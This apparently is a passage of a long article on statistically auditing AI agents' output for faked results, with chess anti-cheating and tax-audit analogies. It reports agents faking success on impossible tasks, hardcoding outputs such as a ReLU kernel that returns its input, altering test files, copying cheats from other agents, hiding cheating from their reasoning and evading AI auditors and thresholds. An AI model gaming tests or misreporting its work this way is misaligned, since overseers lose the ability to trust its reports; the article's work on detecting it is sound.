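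Newer models cheat less, at least on some tests. Faisal cites Gray Swan figures in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1% (interval 1.2% to 7.8%). GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% is far below GPT-5's 76%, but the tests are too different to compare directly. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reported in September, before the latest releases, that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. Both findings could be right, because if evaluators miss more of the sophisticated cheating, measured rates will fall faster than real ones.

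The pass rate on impossible tasks measures how often an agent fakes success when it can't succeed honestly. It isn't the base rate of spurious work, because most real tasks are possible. Suppose 3% of the company's tasks are impossible because of missing data or contradictory instructions. If agents fake success on 54% of those, 1.6% of all work is spurious for this reason alone. If they fake success on 9%, the share falls to 0.3%.

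The evidence conflicts on whether cheating also rises on tasks that are hard but possible. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of harder ones. They suggest that in a difficult task, even finding a way to cheat takes work.

A company can write impossible tasks of its own, such as summarizing an attachment that isn't there or reconciling two sets of accounts that can't agree. Any confident, complete answer is spurious. These tasks show what agents do when they get stuck, but the company still needs to find out how often its real work is spurious.

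### Auditing a random sample

The direct way is to pick results by lottery from everything that comes in, flagged or not, and audit them thoroughly.

Suppose the company audits 300 random results and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all work were spurious, the chance of 300 clean audits would be (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1% that chance is 4.9%, so the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This is the same limit, 3 divided by the number of checks, that applied to false-positive rates, and statisticians call it the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

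So 300 clean audits still allow almost 100 spurious results a month. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Finding a few spurious results also leaves the rate uncertain. Three in 300 gives an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. Over that range, the precision of the company's trigger goes from about 4% to 35%. That is enough to show that most flags are false alarms, but it gives little basis for fine adjustments.

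The calculation assumes that the audited results are independent, and with AI agents they often aren't. All four cheating runs that the Accio Team found came from repeated attempts at one task. If the company's 300 audits cover only 30 jobs with ten runs each, and the runs of a job are either all spurious or all genuine, it has made only 30 independent checks, and the upper limit is about 10%. The company should audit one run from each of 300 jobs.

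Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A base rate measured in a month with little cheating can therefore go out of date within days, even if the company hasn't changed its models or tasks.

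For this reason it is better to spread the audits out than to do them all at once. At ten a day, the company still does 300 a month. If a cheat spread until 44% of results were spurious, the next day's ten audits would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one spurious result.

### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

So far we have assumed that auditors make no mistakes. Real auditors miss some spurious results and judge some genuine ones spurious, which biases the estimate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction in 1978, for medical screening tests.

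Let *b* be the true base rate, *d* the share of spurious results that auditors detect, and *w* the share of genuine results they wrongly condemn. The share they will report as spurious, *a*, is

*a* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *w*

and solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

*b* = (*a* − *w*) / (*d* − *w*)

Suppose auditors check 1,000 random results and flag 25 as spurious, or 2.5%. They detect 80% of spurious results and wrongly flag 1% of genuine ones. The estimated share of spurious results is then (0.025 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.9%. This matches the audit, because if 19 of the 1,000 were spurious, the auditors would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 10 genuine results, for a total of 25. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 3.1%.

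When spurious work is rare, false accusations distort the estimate more than misses do. If the auditors wrongly condemn 2% of genuine results instead of 1%, the estimated base rate from the same 25 reports falls to 0.6%. At 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which means that false accusations could account for all 25 reports or that the estimate of *w* is too high.

Misses matter most when the auditor is an AI model. Zhong and colleagues had two of Anthropic's 2025 models look for cheating in runs that had passed impossible tests. The models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the algorithm problems, but on the larger repair tasks one detected 42% to 50% and the other 57% to 65%. Some agents fooled them with a plausible excuse, such as a need for compatibility with older software. If the auditor makes no false accusations, a reported rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.1% when it detects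 89% of spurious results and 2.4% when it detects 42%. The rule of three needs the same adjustment. If auditors miss half of spurious results, the upper bound on the true rate after 300 clean audits is 2% instead of 1%.

AISI found that models didn't reliably report their cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. On BaitBench, by contrast, most agents showed in their reasoning or notes that they had noticed the problem. An auditor should read the reasoning, but shouldn't assume an agent was honest because its reasoning doesn't mention cheating.

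### Planting known fakes

To use the correction, the company must know *d* and *w*. It can measure *d* by slipping known fakes into the auditors' queue without telling them. If they catch 40 of 50, their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. To measure *w*, the company needs genuine results that someone has already checked very carefully, and it needs more of them than fakes because *w* is small. Even if auditors pass 300 such results without a mistake, *w* could still be 1%.

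The company can use the same planted fakes to test the trigger. The share that the trigger flags can replace the 90% sensitivity assumed in the running example.

The hard part is making fakes that resemble the real ones. Using fakes that the company has already caught makes both the trigger and the auditors seem more accurate than they are. Fakes written by staff may not resemble anything an agent would do. Impossible tasks are a better source, because any pass must be fake and comes from an agent. Zhong and colleagues collected more than 2,300 such fakes from the repair tasks alone. A company could run its own agents on impossible versions of its own tasks and plant the results. These fakes will still over-represent what agents do when they are stuck and under-represent honest mistakes.

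Planting shortcuts is a variant that takes less work. The company can leave a decoy answer file where an agent has no legitimate reason to look and log which agents open it. Efroni (2026) does something similar for ordinary coding tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, arguing that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. The log doesn't require a judge, but it records only the kind of cheating the company anticipated, and agents that ignore the decoy may cheat in other ways.

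The company must remove planted fakes before anyone relies on them and keep them away from its other agents. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A planted fake in a shared project record could therefore spread the kind of cheating that the audits are meant to catch.

### Separate rates for different kinds of work

An overall rate hides large differences between kinds of task if cheating is concentrated in a few of them, as it was on BaitBench and in the Accio Team's audit. The company can take a random sample from each kind of work (stratified sampling). Here it has put half of its 300 audits into data modelling, where it expects cheating.

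| Kind of work | Results a month | Audits | Spurious found | Rate | Estimated spurious results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 60 |
| Documents | 3,000 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Data modelling | 1,000 | 150 | 9 | 6% | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 10 | | 120 |

The overall rate is 120 in 10,000, or 1.2%. Dividing 10 by 300 would give 3.3%, which is too high because data modelling makes up a far larger share of the sample than of the company's work.

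The separate rates matter more than the total because, with the same trigger, a flag on a data model would be right 53% of the time and a flag on a piece of code 15% of the time. The zero for documents is the least certain number in the table. By the rule of three, 50 clean audits are consistent with a rate as high as 6%, or about 180 spurious documents a month, which is more than the estimate for everything else together. The company should therefore use its next spare audits on documents.

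### What audits of flagged work can't show

Random audits look wasteful, since most of them find nothing, and a busy company will be tempted to audit only what the trigger flags.

In the original example, the auditors found 90 spurious results among 585 flags, and another ten were among the 9,415 results that the trigger didn't flag. If the trigger's sensitivity were 30% instead of 90%, the auditors could find the same 90 spurious results in the same 585 flags, but 210 more would be among the unflagged results. The auditors' records would be identical in both cases, so they couldn't tell the cases apart by checking flags, however many they checked.

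Auditing a random sample of the unflagged work can tell the cases apart. If the unflagged work contains 210 spurious results, 300 audits will find about seven on average, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 900. If all 300 come back clean, there could still be up to 94 spurious results by the rule of three, so the company can say only that its trigger catches at least 49% of them.

The company can combine the two kinds of audit by weighting each spurious result by the inverse of its chance of being audited. Each one among the flags counts once, because the auditors checked every flag. Each one in the random sample counts as about 31, because the auditors checked 300 out of 9,415. If they find 90 in the flags and one in the sample, the estimated total is about 121.

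Tax authorities face the same choice. The US Internal Revenue Service audits tax returns to recover unpaid money, but it also needs to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. It recovers more if it audits only the most suspicious returns, but learns little about the rest, while random audits give it a good estimate but take up most of its time with honest taxpayers.

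Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency on a way to do both with one set of audits. A model predicts how much each return understates the tax owed. The method groups returns by that prediction and draws more audits from the groups with high predictions, but gives every return some chance of selection. It then weights each finding by the inverse of that chance, as in the example above. On data from the agency, this recovered about as much money as methods aimed mainly at recovery and gave an unbiased estimate of the total.

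The company would lose fairly little by taking the same approach. After its agents improved, its 585 audits a month found about 13 spurious results among the 4,050 flags. If it moves 150 of those audits to the 5,950 unflagged results, it finds about ten. It catches about three fewer a month but gets a running check on what the trigger misses. The check is noisy, because a single spurious result among those 150 adds about 40 to the month's estimate. The company should combine several months of results before it trusts the estimate, as long as its agents and tasks haven't changed much over that time.

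## Choosing the cut-off from the costs of audits and misses

Once the company has a base rate and a likelihood ratio, it can work out how likely a flagged result is to be spurious. Whether to audit the result then depends on how much the audit would cost and how much the company would lose by accepting a spurious result. A 15% chance that the result is spurious justifies a $500 audit if accepting it would cost the company $50,000, but not if it would cost $1,000.

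### The break-even probability

Let *C* be the cost of an audit, *L* the loss from accepting a spurious result, and *s* the chance that an audit catches a spurious result. (Earlier, *s* stood for the trigger's sensitivity.) If a result has a probability *P* of being spurious, given everything the company knows about it, an audit prevents an expected loss of *P* × *s* × *L*. The audit pays for itself when that is more than *C*, which means when

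*P* > *C* / (*sL*)

With *C* = $500, *s* = 0.8 and *L* = $5,000, the company should audit any result that is more than 12.5% likely to be spurious.

The same rule gives a minimum likelihood ratio. If the base rate is *b*, an audit pays when

likelihood ratio > [*C* / (*sL* − *C*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*]

The first factor is the break-even probability written as odds, here 1 to 7. The second is the prior odds that the work is genuine, here 99 to 1. Multiplying them gives a minimum ratio of about 14. The company's 98% trigger had a ratio of 18 when it was new, so its flags were worth auditing. After the agents improved, the ratio fell to 2.25.

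Auditing the early trigger's 585 flags costs $292,500 a month and saves $360,000, because the auditors catch 72 of the 90 spurious results among them. Auditing the later trigger's 4,050 flags costs just over $2.0 million and saves the same amount. The table shows how this comparison changes with the loss from a miss.

| Loss from a miss | Break-even probability | Minimum likelihood ratio | Early trigger, net per month | Later trigger, net per month |
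|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 12.5% | 14 | +$67,500 | −$1,665,000 |
| $20,000 | 3.1% | 3.2 | +$1,147,500 | −$585,000 |
| $50,000 | 1.25% | 1.25 | +$3,307,500 | +$1,575,000 |

So a trigger can be worth keeping even when only 2% of its flags are correct. If each miss costs $50,000, scrapping it because 44 in 45 flags are false alarms may be an expensive mistake.

An audit's quality matters as much as its price. Zhong and colleagues' weaker AI auditor caught as little as 42% of the cheating on large repair tasks. At *s* = 0.42 and a $5,000 loss, the break-even probability rises to 24%, and even the early trigger loses money.

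Audits can also do harm by condemning good work. If auditors wrongly reject a share *w* of genuine results, and each wrong rejection costs *W*, the break-even probability becomes

(*C* + *wW*) / (*sL* + *wW*)

If *w* is 1% and redoing a rejected piece of work costs $20,000, the break-even probability rises from 12.5% to 16.7%, just above the early trigger's precision of 15%.

### Flags that pay only on average

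The early trigger makes money overall, but some of its flags may not. Suppose its 585 flags divide as follows.

| Score | Genuine | Spurious | Precision | Audit cost | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | 195 | 75 | 28% | $135,000 | $300,000 |
| 98% to 99% | 300 | 15 | 5% | $157,500 | $60,000 |

The company loses $97,500 a month by auditing results between 98% and 99%, but the loss is easy to miss because audits of higher scores keep the total positive. Raising the threshold to 99% increases the monthly gain from $67,500 to $165,000, even though 15 more fakes go unaudited.

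To find the best threshold, the company should start at the top and lower it until auditing the next band of results would cost more than it saves. This requires a likelihood ratio for each band, so the company needs audited results from each one. With little data, it can estimate ratios for only about two or three wide bands.

### A cheap check before the audit

At a $5,000 loss, the later trigger costs far too much because every flagged result goes straight to a $500 audit. Suppose the company first gives each flagged result a $20 recheck, such as a quick rerun on fresh data. The recheck sends the auditors 95% of the spurious results and 5% of the genuine ones.

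Rechecking 4,050 flags costs $81,000. About 86 spurious results and 198 genuine ones then go to full audits, which cost another $142,000, bringing the total to about $223,000. The auditors catch 80% of the spurious results they receive, which saves $342,000, so the trigger now gains about $119,000 a month instead of losing $1.7 million.

The recheck has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, and it raises the probability that a flagged result is spurious from 2% to 30%. It also lowers the break-even probability for acting on a result from 12.5%, for a direct audit, to 1.3%. The company still needs the trigger because the base rate across all 10,000 results is only 1%, and rechecking all of them would lose $115,000 a month.

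The gain depends on the recheck clearing honest work and catching fakes that have already fooled the original test. The arrangement would lose money if the recheck sent on more than about 11% of the genuine flags instead of 5%. A recheck that reruns the same faulty test could miss half of the fakes, and then the company would spend about $203,000 to save $180,000. The company therefore has to measure the recheck's 95% and 5% rates on flagged results, since the rates for ordinary work may be different.

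Chess officials use a similar two-step check to catch players who get secret help from a computer. The method comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. According to his *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* (2017), the screening takes 5 to 10 minutes of computing time a game, and the full test takes 4 to 8 hours.

The screening compares a player's moves with a computer's and scores the result on the scale of heads in 100 coin flips, where 50 is normal for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5. Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, explains that a score of 65 occurs naturally about once in 750 times, and that arbiters might dismiss a complaint about a player who scores under 60 unless they have more specific evidence. When a high score leads to a full test, the test most often finds that the player had unusually easy choices.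 The full test allows for this, and the score often falls back to normal.

### Spending a fixed audit budget

The break-even rule assumes that the company can buy as many audits as it wants. If it can't, it should rank the flags by expected saving per dollar, *P* × *s* × *L* / *C*, and audit from the top until the money runs out. This order can differ from a ranking by suspicion alone, as in the following example, where *s* is again 0.8.

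| Flagged work | Chance it is spurious | Loss from a miss | Audit cost | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data model for an internal report | 53% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0.85 |
| Code | 15% | $5,000 | $500 | $1.20 |
| Contract summary | 2% | $100,000 | $400 | $4.00 |

The data model is probably a fake, but auditing it costs more than it saves. Auditors should start with the contract summary, even though it is almost certainly fine.

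The ranking also shows how much a limited audit budget costs. If a miss costs $50,000, auditing one of the later trigger's flags saves $889 on average and costs $500. A company with staff for only 585 audits leaves 3,465 of those flags unchecked and gives up about $1.3 million a month in net savings. It should hire more auditors or add a recheck before spending more time on the threshold.

### Losses too rare to measure

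*L* is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose most missed fakes cost about $5,000, but occasionally one causes a $100 million failure. Such failures add $100,000 to the average loss if they happen once in 1,000 misses, but only $1,000 if they happen once in 100,000.

The company can't tell from its own history which is right. With the early trigger, it misses about 28 spurious results a month (ten that aren't flagged and 18 that the auditors fail to catch), or 336 a year. By the rule of three, a year without a disaster is consistent with a disaster rate of up to 0.9% per miss. At that rate, the average loss per miss would be about $900,000.

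It is easier to work backwards and ask how large *L* must be for each policy to pay.

| Policy after the agents improved | Average loss at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| Recheck each flag, then audit what remains | $3,300 |
| Audit every flag directly | $28,000 |
| Audit the unflagged results as well | $372,000 |

The figure in the first row is low enough that the company can adopt that policy without knowing much about disasters. For the second row, it has to decide whether more than about one miss in 4,300 would cause a $100 million failure. The answer is still a guess, but people who know the work can debate it sensibly.

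A single average for all work is also misleading, because most tasks can't cause a $100 million loss. The company should apply the third row only to the few that can, such as changes to a payment system. For the rest, it can use the ordinary $5,000.

### How chess predicts a player's moves

Chess programs, called engines, are now far stronger than any human, so a player who copies their moves plays suspiciously well. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) publishes numerical thresholds for when play is too good, which are an example of thresholds set where a mistake can end someone's career.

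Regan's full test starts by having an engine value every legal move in a position, measured in pawns. The model then predicts how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each move. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, gives the formula. If the best move has probability *p*₁, a move that is worse by δ pawns has probability

*p*₁^*r*, where *r* = exp((δ/*a*)^*k*)

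A lower *a* means the player is better at noticing small differences between moves, and a higher *k* means the player avoids large mistakes more reliably. Regan fitted both to large numbers of games between players of similar rating. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1, which determines *p*₁.

*Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, lists values close to *a* = 0.08 and *k* = 0.5 for a strong grandmaster. Suppose a player with these exact values has four legal moves, three of them worse than the best by 0.08, 0.32 and 0.72 pawns. The exponents are 2.7, 7.4 and 20, and the player should choose the best move 65% of the time, the second 31%, the third 4% and the last almost never. Without the second move, the best move's share would rise to 80%, because the choice would be easier.

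The expected number of matches with the engine is the sum of the best-move probabilities over many positions. Suppose a player makes 200 relevant moves in nine games, each with a 60% chance of matching. The expected number is 120, with a standard deviation of 6.9. If the player matches 150 times, the z-score is 30/6.9, or 4.3. Choices within a game are not quite independent, so *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) lowers such scores by 10% to 15%, here to about 3.8. A second test also counts equally good moves as matches, and a third measures how much the player's weaker moves worsened the position. The three results are combined into one overall score.

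Adjusting for easy positions matters. In September 2022, Hans Niemann beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, who then hinted that Niemann had cheated. The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, reports that Niemann matched the engine on 71% of moves, about ten points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually would. But the game offered many obvious moves, so the model had projected 69%. Regan put the performance at one standard deviation above normal.

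### What a z-score of 4 proves

An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 31,574 performances. As with the company's trigger, the chance that a player with that score cheated depends on the base rate of cheating. Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, compared with one in 50 to 200 online.

If one in every 10,000 players cheated in person, 315,740 performances would include about 32 by cheats, and about ten honest players would score 4 or more by luck. Even if every cheat also scored at least 4, ten of the 42 high scorers would be innocent, or about one in four. Online, with one cheat in 50, the same number of performances would include about 6,300 by cheats and still only about ten high scores by honest players.

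The one-in-four figure is optimistic because it assumes that the test catches every cheat. If only one cheat in ten scores 4 or more, the high scorers include about three cheats and ten honest players, so about three quarters of them are innocent. Regan argues that a less sensitive test leaves the odds unchanged because honest players would also be less likely to reach 4. This is hard to reconcile with his calibration, which makes honest players' scores follow the bell curve and so fixes the share of them above 4, no matter how few cheats score that high.

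### Screening many results at once

With 10,000 results a month and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company should expect about ten false flags a month. In chess, notable events produce about 100,000 performances a year, so roughly three honest players a year should have a z-score above 4. In 2023, Regan found one extreme screening score, a 75, for a player rated in the 1400s who won only 4 points from 9 games.

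The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To have at most a 5% chance of any false flags in 10,000 results, the company would need a false-positive rate of 5 in a million, or a z-score of 4.4. That is far too strict for an audit trigger, because ten false flags cost $5,000 to audit and catching two fakes would cover that expense.

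Screening more results does not make any particular flag less reliable, as long as the base rate stays the same. Doubling the number of results doubles both the honest outliers and the fakes. A company that has already used the base rate to calculate *P* should therefore not lower *P* again for the number of results. For the z-score of 5, Regan suggests weighing honest outliers against the real cases that arrive in the same period. Dividing the score's odds by 100,000 performances leaves a 1 in 35 chance of error, which sounds too high. But if one performance in 10,000 involves cheating, there are about ten cheats a year, compared with one honest score above 5 every 35 years.

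A correction *is* necessary when someone looks at the same result in many ways and reports the most suspicious one. A nine-game tournament contains 45 runs of one or more consecutive games. If an investigator tests them all and finds one with a z-score of 4, the chance that an honest player would produce at least one such run could be as high as 1 in 700. A company has the same problem if its trigger fires whenever any of 20 measures looks odd. If each measure has a 0.1% false-positive rate, the combined rate is about 2%.

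### FIDE's thresholds for a presumption of cheating

Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a z-score above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE brings a disciplinary case, the player has to prove innocence. Honest players exceed 5.00 about once in 3.5 million performances and 4.25 about once in 94,000. If one player in 10,000 cheats in person and one in 100 cheats online, the odds that a player above the threshold cheated are roughly 350 to 1 in person and 950 to 1 online, again assuming every cheat reaches the threshold. FIDE aims for 99% to 99.9% confidence, which is how it interprets the "comfortable satisfaction" standard used by the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

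The company needed only 12.5% to justify an audit. FIDE's figure is much higher because FIDE is deciding when to presume guilt. The same reasoning applies, with the harm of a wrongful conviction in place of the audit's price. Regan prefers 99.5%, which means treating a wrongful conviction as 199 times worse than letting a cheat go. Even that would be too low for online chess, which Regan notes has more than 10,000 cases a year, because an error rate of 1 in 200 would mean 50 wrongful convictions. A company that wants to reject agents' work automatically, without an audit, also needs this kind of threshold.

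FIDE lets officials use a z-score of 2.50 or more to support other evidence of cheating. About one in 161 honest performances scores that high. Suppose a phone in a player's pocket makes cheating 30% likely. If every cheat would score at least 2.50, such a score raises the probability to almost 99%. A company can use an agent's log in the same way. If the log shows that the agent opened a file of answers, a score that would normally be too low to audit becomes worth auditing.

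The extra evidence has to bear on cheating, though. Regan gives the example of a player in green sneakers, which is rare but irrelevant. A heavy sweater in hot June weather might matter, since it could hide a device. In one such case the player's z-score was 3.29, about 1 in 2,000. If ten players a year dress that way, an honest one should produce the combination once in 200 years. But an official who keeps a list of ten such oddities will wrongly suspect someone about once in 20 years. (In this case, a sharper model and more games later raised the score above 6.)

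FIDE also treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. In July 2026, its ethics commission banned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about other players. According to FIDE, the commission found that linking named players with cheating without enough verification had exposed them to unjustified reputational and psychological harm. When a flag on an agent's work also casts suspicion on the team that runs it, the company should include the harm to that team in its costs and keep the flag confidential until the audit is done.

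### Cheats who stay below the threshold

Several critics think FIDE's thresholds let careful cheats escape. According to Time, grandmaster Fabiano Caruana takes Regan's calculations with "a large grain of salt" because he knows of a cheat the method missed. Another grandmaster, Evgeny Gleizerov, argues that such algorithms catch crude cheats but protect smart ones from suspicion. A player could consult an engine only occasionally, or choose its fourth- or fifth-best move. Oxera adds that a top player may need help only once or twice in a game. If most cheats are this careful, it says, most players with very high scores could be honest.

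Regan told Time, "It's fair enough to lament that my test is not so sensitive," and he accepts that someone who cheats once or twice a game could benefit without being caught. But he says that patterns emerge over time, and that as a general rule he could catch a player who cheats three times a game over nine games.

That is doubtful if catching a player means reaching a z-score of 5.00. In the example with 200 moves, 27 assisted moves add at most 27 expected matches, which gives a z-score of about 3.4 after the adjustment, and less if the player would have found some of those moves anyway. Reaching 5.00 takes about 40 extra matches. The other two tests may strengthen the case, but such a player would more likely end up in the range where FIDE requires other evidence. FIDE seems to have wanted other evidence whatever the score, since one of its officials said in 2022 that it had never penalised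 a player on statistics alone.

Critics also say that the method accuses honest players. Oxera cites a 2015 study by David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro, who applied it to 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating with an engine was nearly impossible, and found at least 92 suspicious players. If the scores followed the bell curve, a threshold of 4.5 should have flagged about one at most. Regan replies that the study seems to have misunderstood his procedure by treating a player's rank among all players as a z-score. That is a fair objection to the method he describes, because somebody always has to rank first. (A player who is improving quickly can also get a high score honestly, if the official rating lags behind.)

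A company can't solve the problem of careful cheats by lowering its threshold. If an agent, or the people who configure it, can learn that results above 98% go to audit, fakes can score 97%. Lowering the threshold to 96% sends more genuine work to audit and moves the fakes to 95%. The company may even accidentally teach agents to stay below the threshold if it keeps the ones that never get caught.

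Random audits don't have this weakness, because they can catch a fake whatever its score. With 150 random audits a month among the 5,950 unflagged results, as before, a fake below the threshold has about a 2% chance of being caught. That won't stop an agent that cheats once, but an agent that submits 100 such fakes has an 87% chance of being caught at least once.

These audits fail the break-even rule. They cost $75,000 a month and, if only ten unflagged results are spurious, prevent about $1,000 in losses. That leaves the company with about $45,000 of the $119,000 it gained from the trigger and recheck. But the figure of ten assumes that fakes haven't moved below the threshold. If 300 had, the same audits would catch about six a month, and the company would know that its trigger had stopped working.

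## Telling excellence from fakery after a flag

A flag means a result is unusual, but the cause could be skill, luck, a mistake, a broken test or cheating. To find out which, the company needs checks that tend to come out differently for genuine and fake results. The table lists five, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Genuine result | Fake | How honest work can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
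| Rerun on fresh inputs | Scores about the same | Loses its gain if it relied on stored answers | The first score was the lucky best of many |
| Hidden test cases | Passes nearly all | Fails where the visible tests didn't reach | It is too slow, or wrong in one rare case |
| Parallel task | Agent succeeds about as often as before | Agent fails once the loophole is gone | Bad luck on a single task |
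| Recomputing from raw data | Gives the same figures | Figures don't follow from the data | Nobody recorded which data the agent left out |
| Expert review | Method explains the result | Method can't account for it | Expert takes an unfamiliar method for a mistake |

Each check changes the odds in the same way as the flag did. Suppose 95% of genuine results and 30% of spurious ones pass a set of hidden tests. If a flagged result was 15% likely to be spurious, passing lowers that to about 5%. This is below the 12.5% at which a $500 audit pays, so the company can release it. Failing raises the probability to 71%, which justifies a full audit but not an accusation. (Two checks with the same blind spot should count only once.)

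### Fresh inputs and a fairer comparison

To expose a fake, fresh inputs have to cover cases the original test missed. In *KernelBench-Verified*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write a GPU program for ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The standard test used random numbers between 0 and 1, for which the correct answer is the input itself. GPT-5.5's program returned its input unchanged and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. New random numbers from the same range would not have revealed the trick, but negative numbers did.

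Changing the size of the input would not have exposed the shortcut, because the program skipped the work only when the array had exactly the size used in the test. The benchmark's hidden tests therefore keep the size and vary the values, using the original numbers, numbers three times as large, numbers a hundredth as large, and negative ones. The researchers first ran the PyTorch version on every hidden test and dropped the 2 in 1,000 that it failed, since a program that did the full calculation could have failed them too.

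The same tests also catch honest mistakes. Another GPT-5.5 program calculated a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. That formula is mathematically correct, but it loses accuracy when a computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The program passed the standard test, then gave answers that were off by up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. We can classify this as a bug because the program did all the required work.

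With the hidden tests and a fairer comparison program, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were on average slower than PyTorch. Most of that drop came from the fairer comparison rather than from cheating. Recent NVIDIA chips have a faster mode for multiplying 32-bit matrices at slightly lower precision, and a programmer can turn it on with one line of code. The old comparison program left it off, so a program that only turned it on looked like a large improvement. On problems that chain several operations together, the fairer comparison alone cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations, where tricks like the ReLU one are easiest.

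An auditor who looked only for cheating would have missed the main cause. Checking the comparison first makes sense because it takes little time and one correction applies to every result that used it.

After both corrections, 453 programs still beat PyTorch. Two AI models checked the code of all 453, and both flagged six as suspicious. Human reviewers cleared two of the six, which had fixed the length of their loops in advance, a normal way to speed up GPU code. They confirmed that the other four were cheating, so the hidden tests had missed at least four fakes.

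### Hidden tests, code inspection and file monitoring

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tried several checks on the same work. They gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent worked in a folder containing the tests and the program that ran them, and could read or change either. The researchers secretly held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten. They also watched for changes to the test files and had AI models read the finished code. People reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

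Nine of the problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several correct answers. The table shows what reviewers found when a solution passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

| | Honest attempt | Rough shortcut | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 problems with sound tests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 problems with faulty tests | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A rough shortcut here is a program that handles many cases but doesn't solve the general problem, such as one that always answers zero for large inputs. Of the four honest attempts, three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case. If a company treated every hidden failure as cheating, it would be wrong about seven of the nine solutions to problems with sound tests.

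Each honest attempt failed only one hidden test, so the number of failures is a useful but unreliable clue. Agents often combined stored answers with a real method, which let them pass many of the hidden tests too. Three of the Anthropic agent's shortcuts passed every hidden test because the test cases for that problem were poorly chosen.

Every file-monitoring alert came from a run whose solution worked. The Google agent deleted the test program in at least five runs, but only after its solution had passed, probably because it was trained to clean up after itself. In another run, it removed the time limit from the test program. Reviewers counted that as cheating, but the submitted solution was correct by the original tests. A company can use file logs to detect misbehavior, but it still has to test the solution to find out whether it works.

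Code inspection worked best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no cheating that the reviewers knew of, although they didn't read every unflagged solution. But these programs were short, and AI judges did much worse on the large repair tasks in ImpossibleBench.

Legitimate code can also look like cheating. For one problem with faulty tests, an agent's program calculated the right answer, compared it with a list of values from the tests, and used the match to decide how many decimal places to print. GPT-5 flagged this as cheating. The reviewers judged it legitimate because the program really did calculate the answer and the tests required an arbitrary number of decimals.

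### A supervised retest at Garfield High School

A parallel task is a new task of the same kind and difficulty, which the agent does under closer supervision. Schools use retests in the same way. In 1982 the exam board suspected 14 students at Garfield High School in East Los Angeles of cheating on the Advanced Placement calculus exam, a university-level test. It offered them a heavily supervised retest, and all 12 who accepted passed. If each had only an even chance of passing honestly, all 12 would pass about once in 4,096 times.

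So the students could do calculus, but some of them had probably copied anyway. In 1987, ten former Garfield students let the journalist Jay Mathews see their original papers. Mathews writes in the Los Angeles Times' *Lessons for a lifetime* that nine had made the same mistake on one question, and that two of the nine admitted there had been copying as time ran out. The exam board had good reason to be suspicious, but the retest could show only whether the students had the ability their scores implied, not whether they had copied on the first exam.

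Matching mistakes are better evidence of copying than matching correct answers, because honest students also agree when they are right. But classmates can learn the same mistake from the same teacher. This matters even more with AI agents, because two copies of one model often make the same mistake without any contact. A shared error is therefore weak evidence of copying unless the agents use different models.

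One parallel task isn't enough to judge an agent. Suppose an honest agent succeeds at 80% of such tasks, while an agent that has been faking can really do only 20%. After one task, the company would misjudge either agent 20% of the time. With five tasks and a pass mark of three, it would misjudge either one about 6% of the time. The test works only if the supervision closes the loophole, because an agent that can still open the answer file will pass all five tasks.

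### Carlisle's screen and the Mediterranean diet trial

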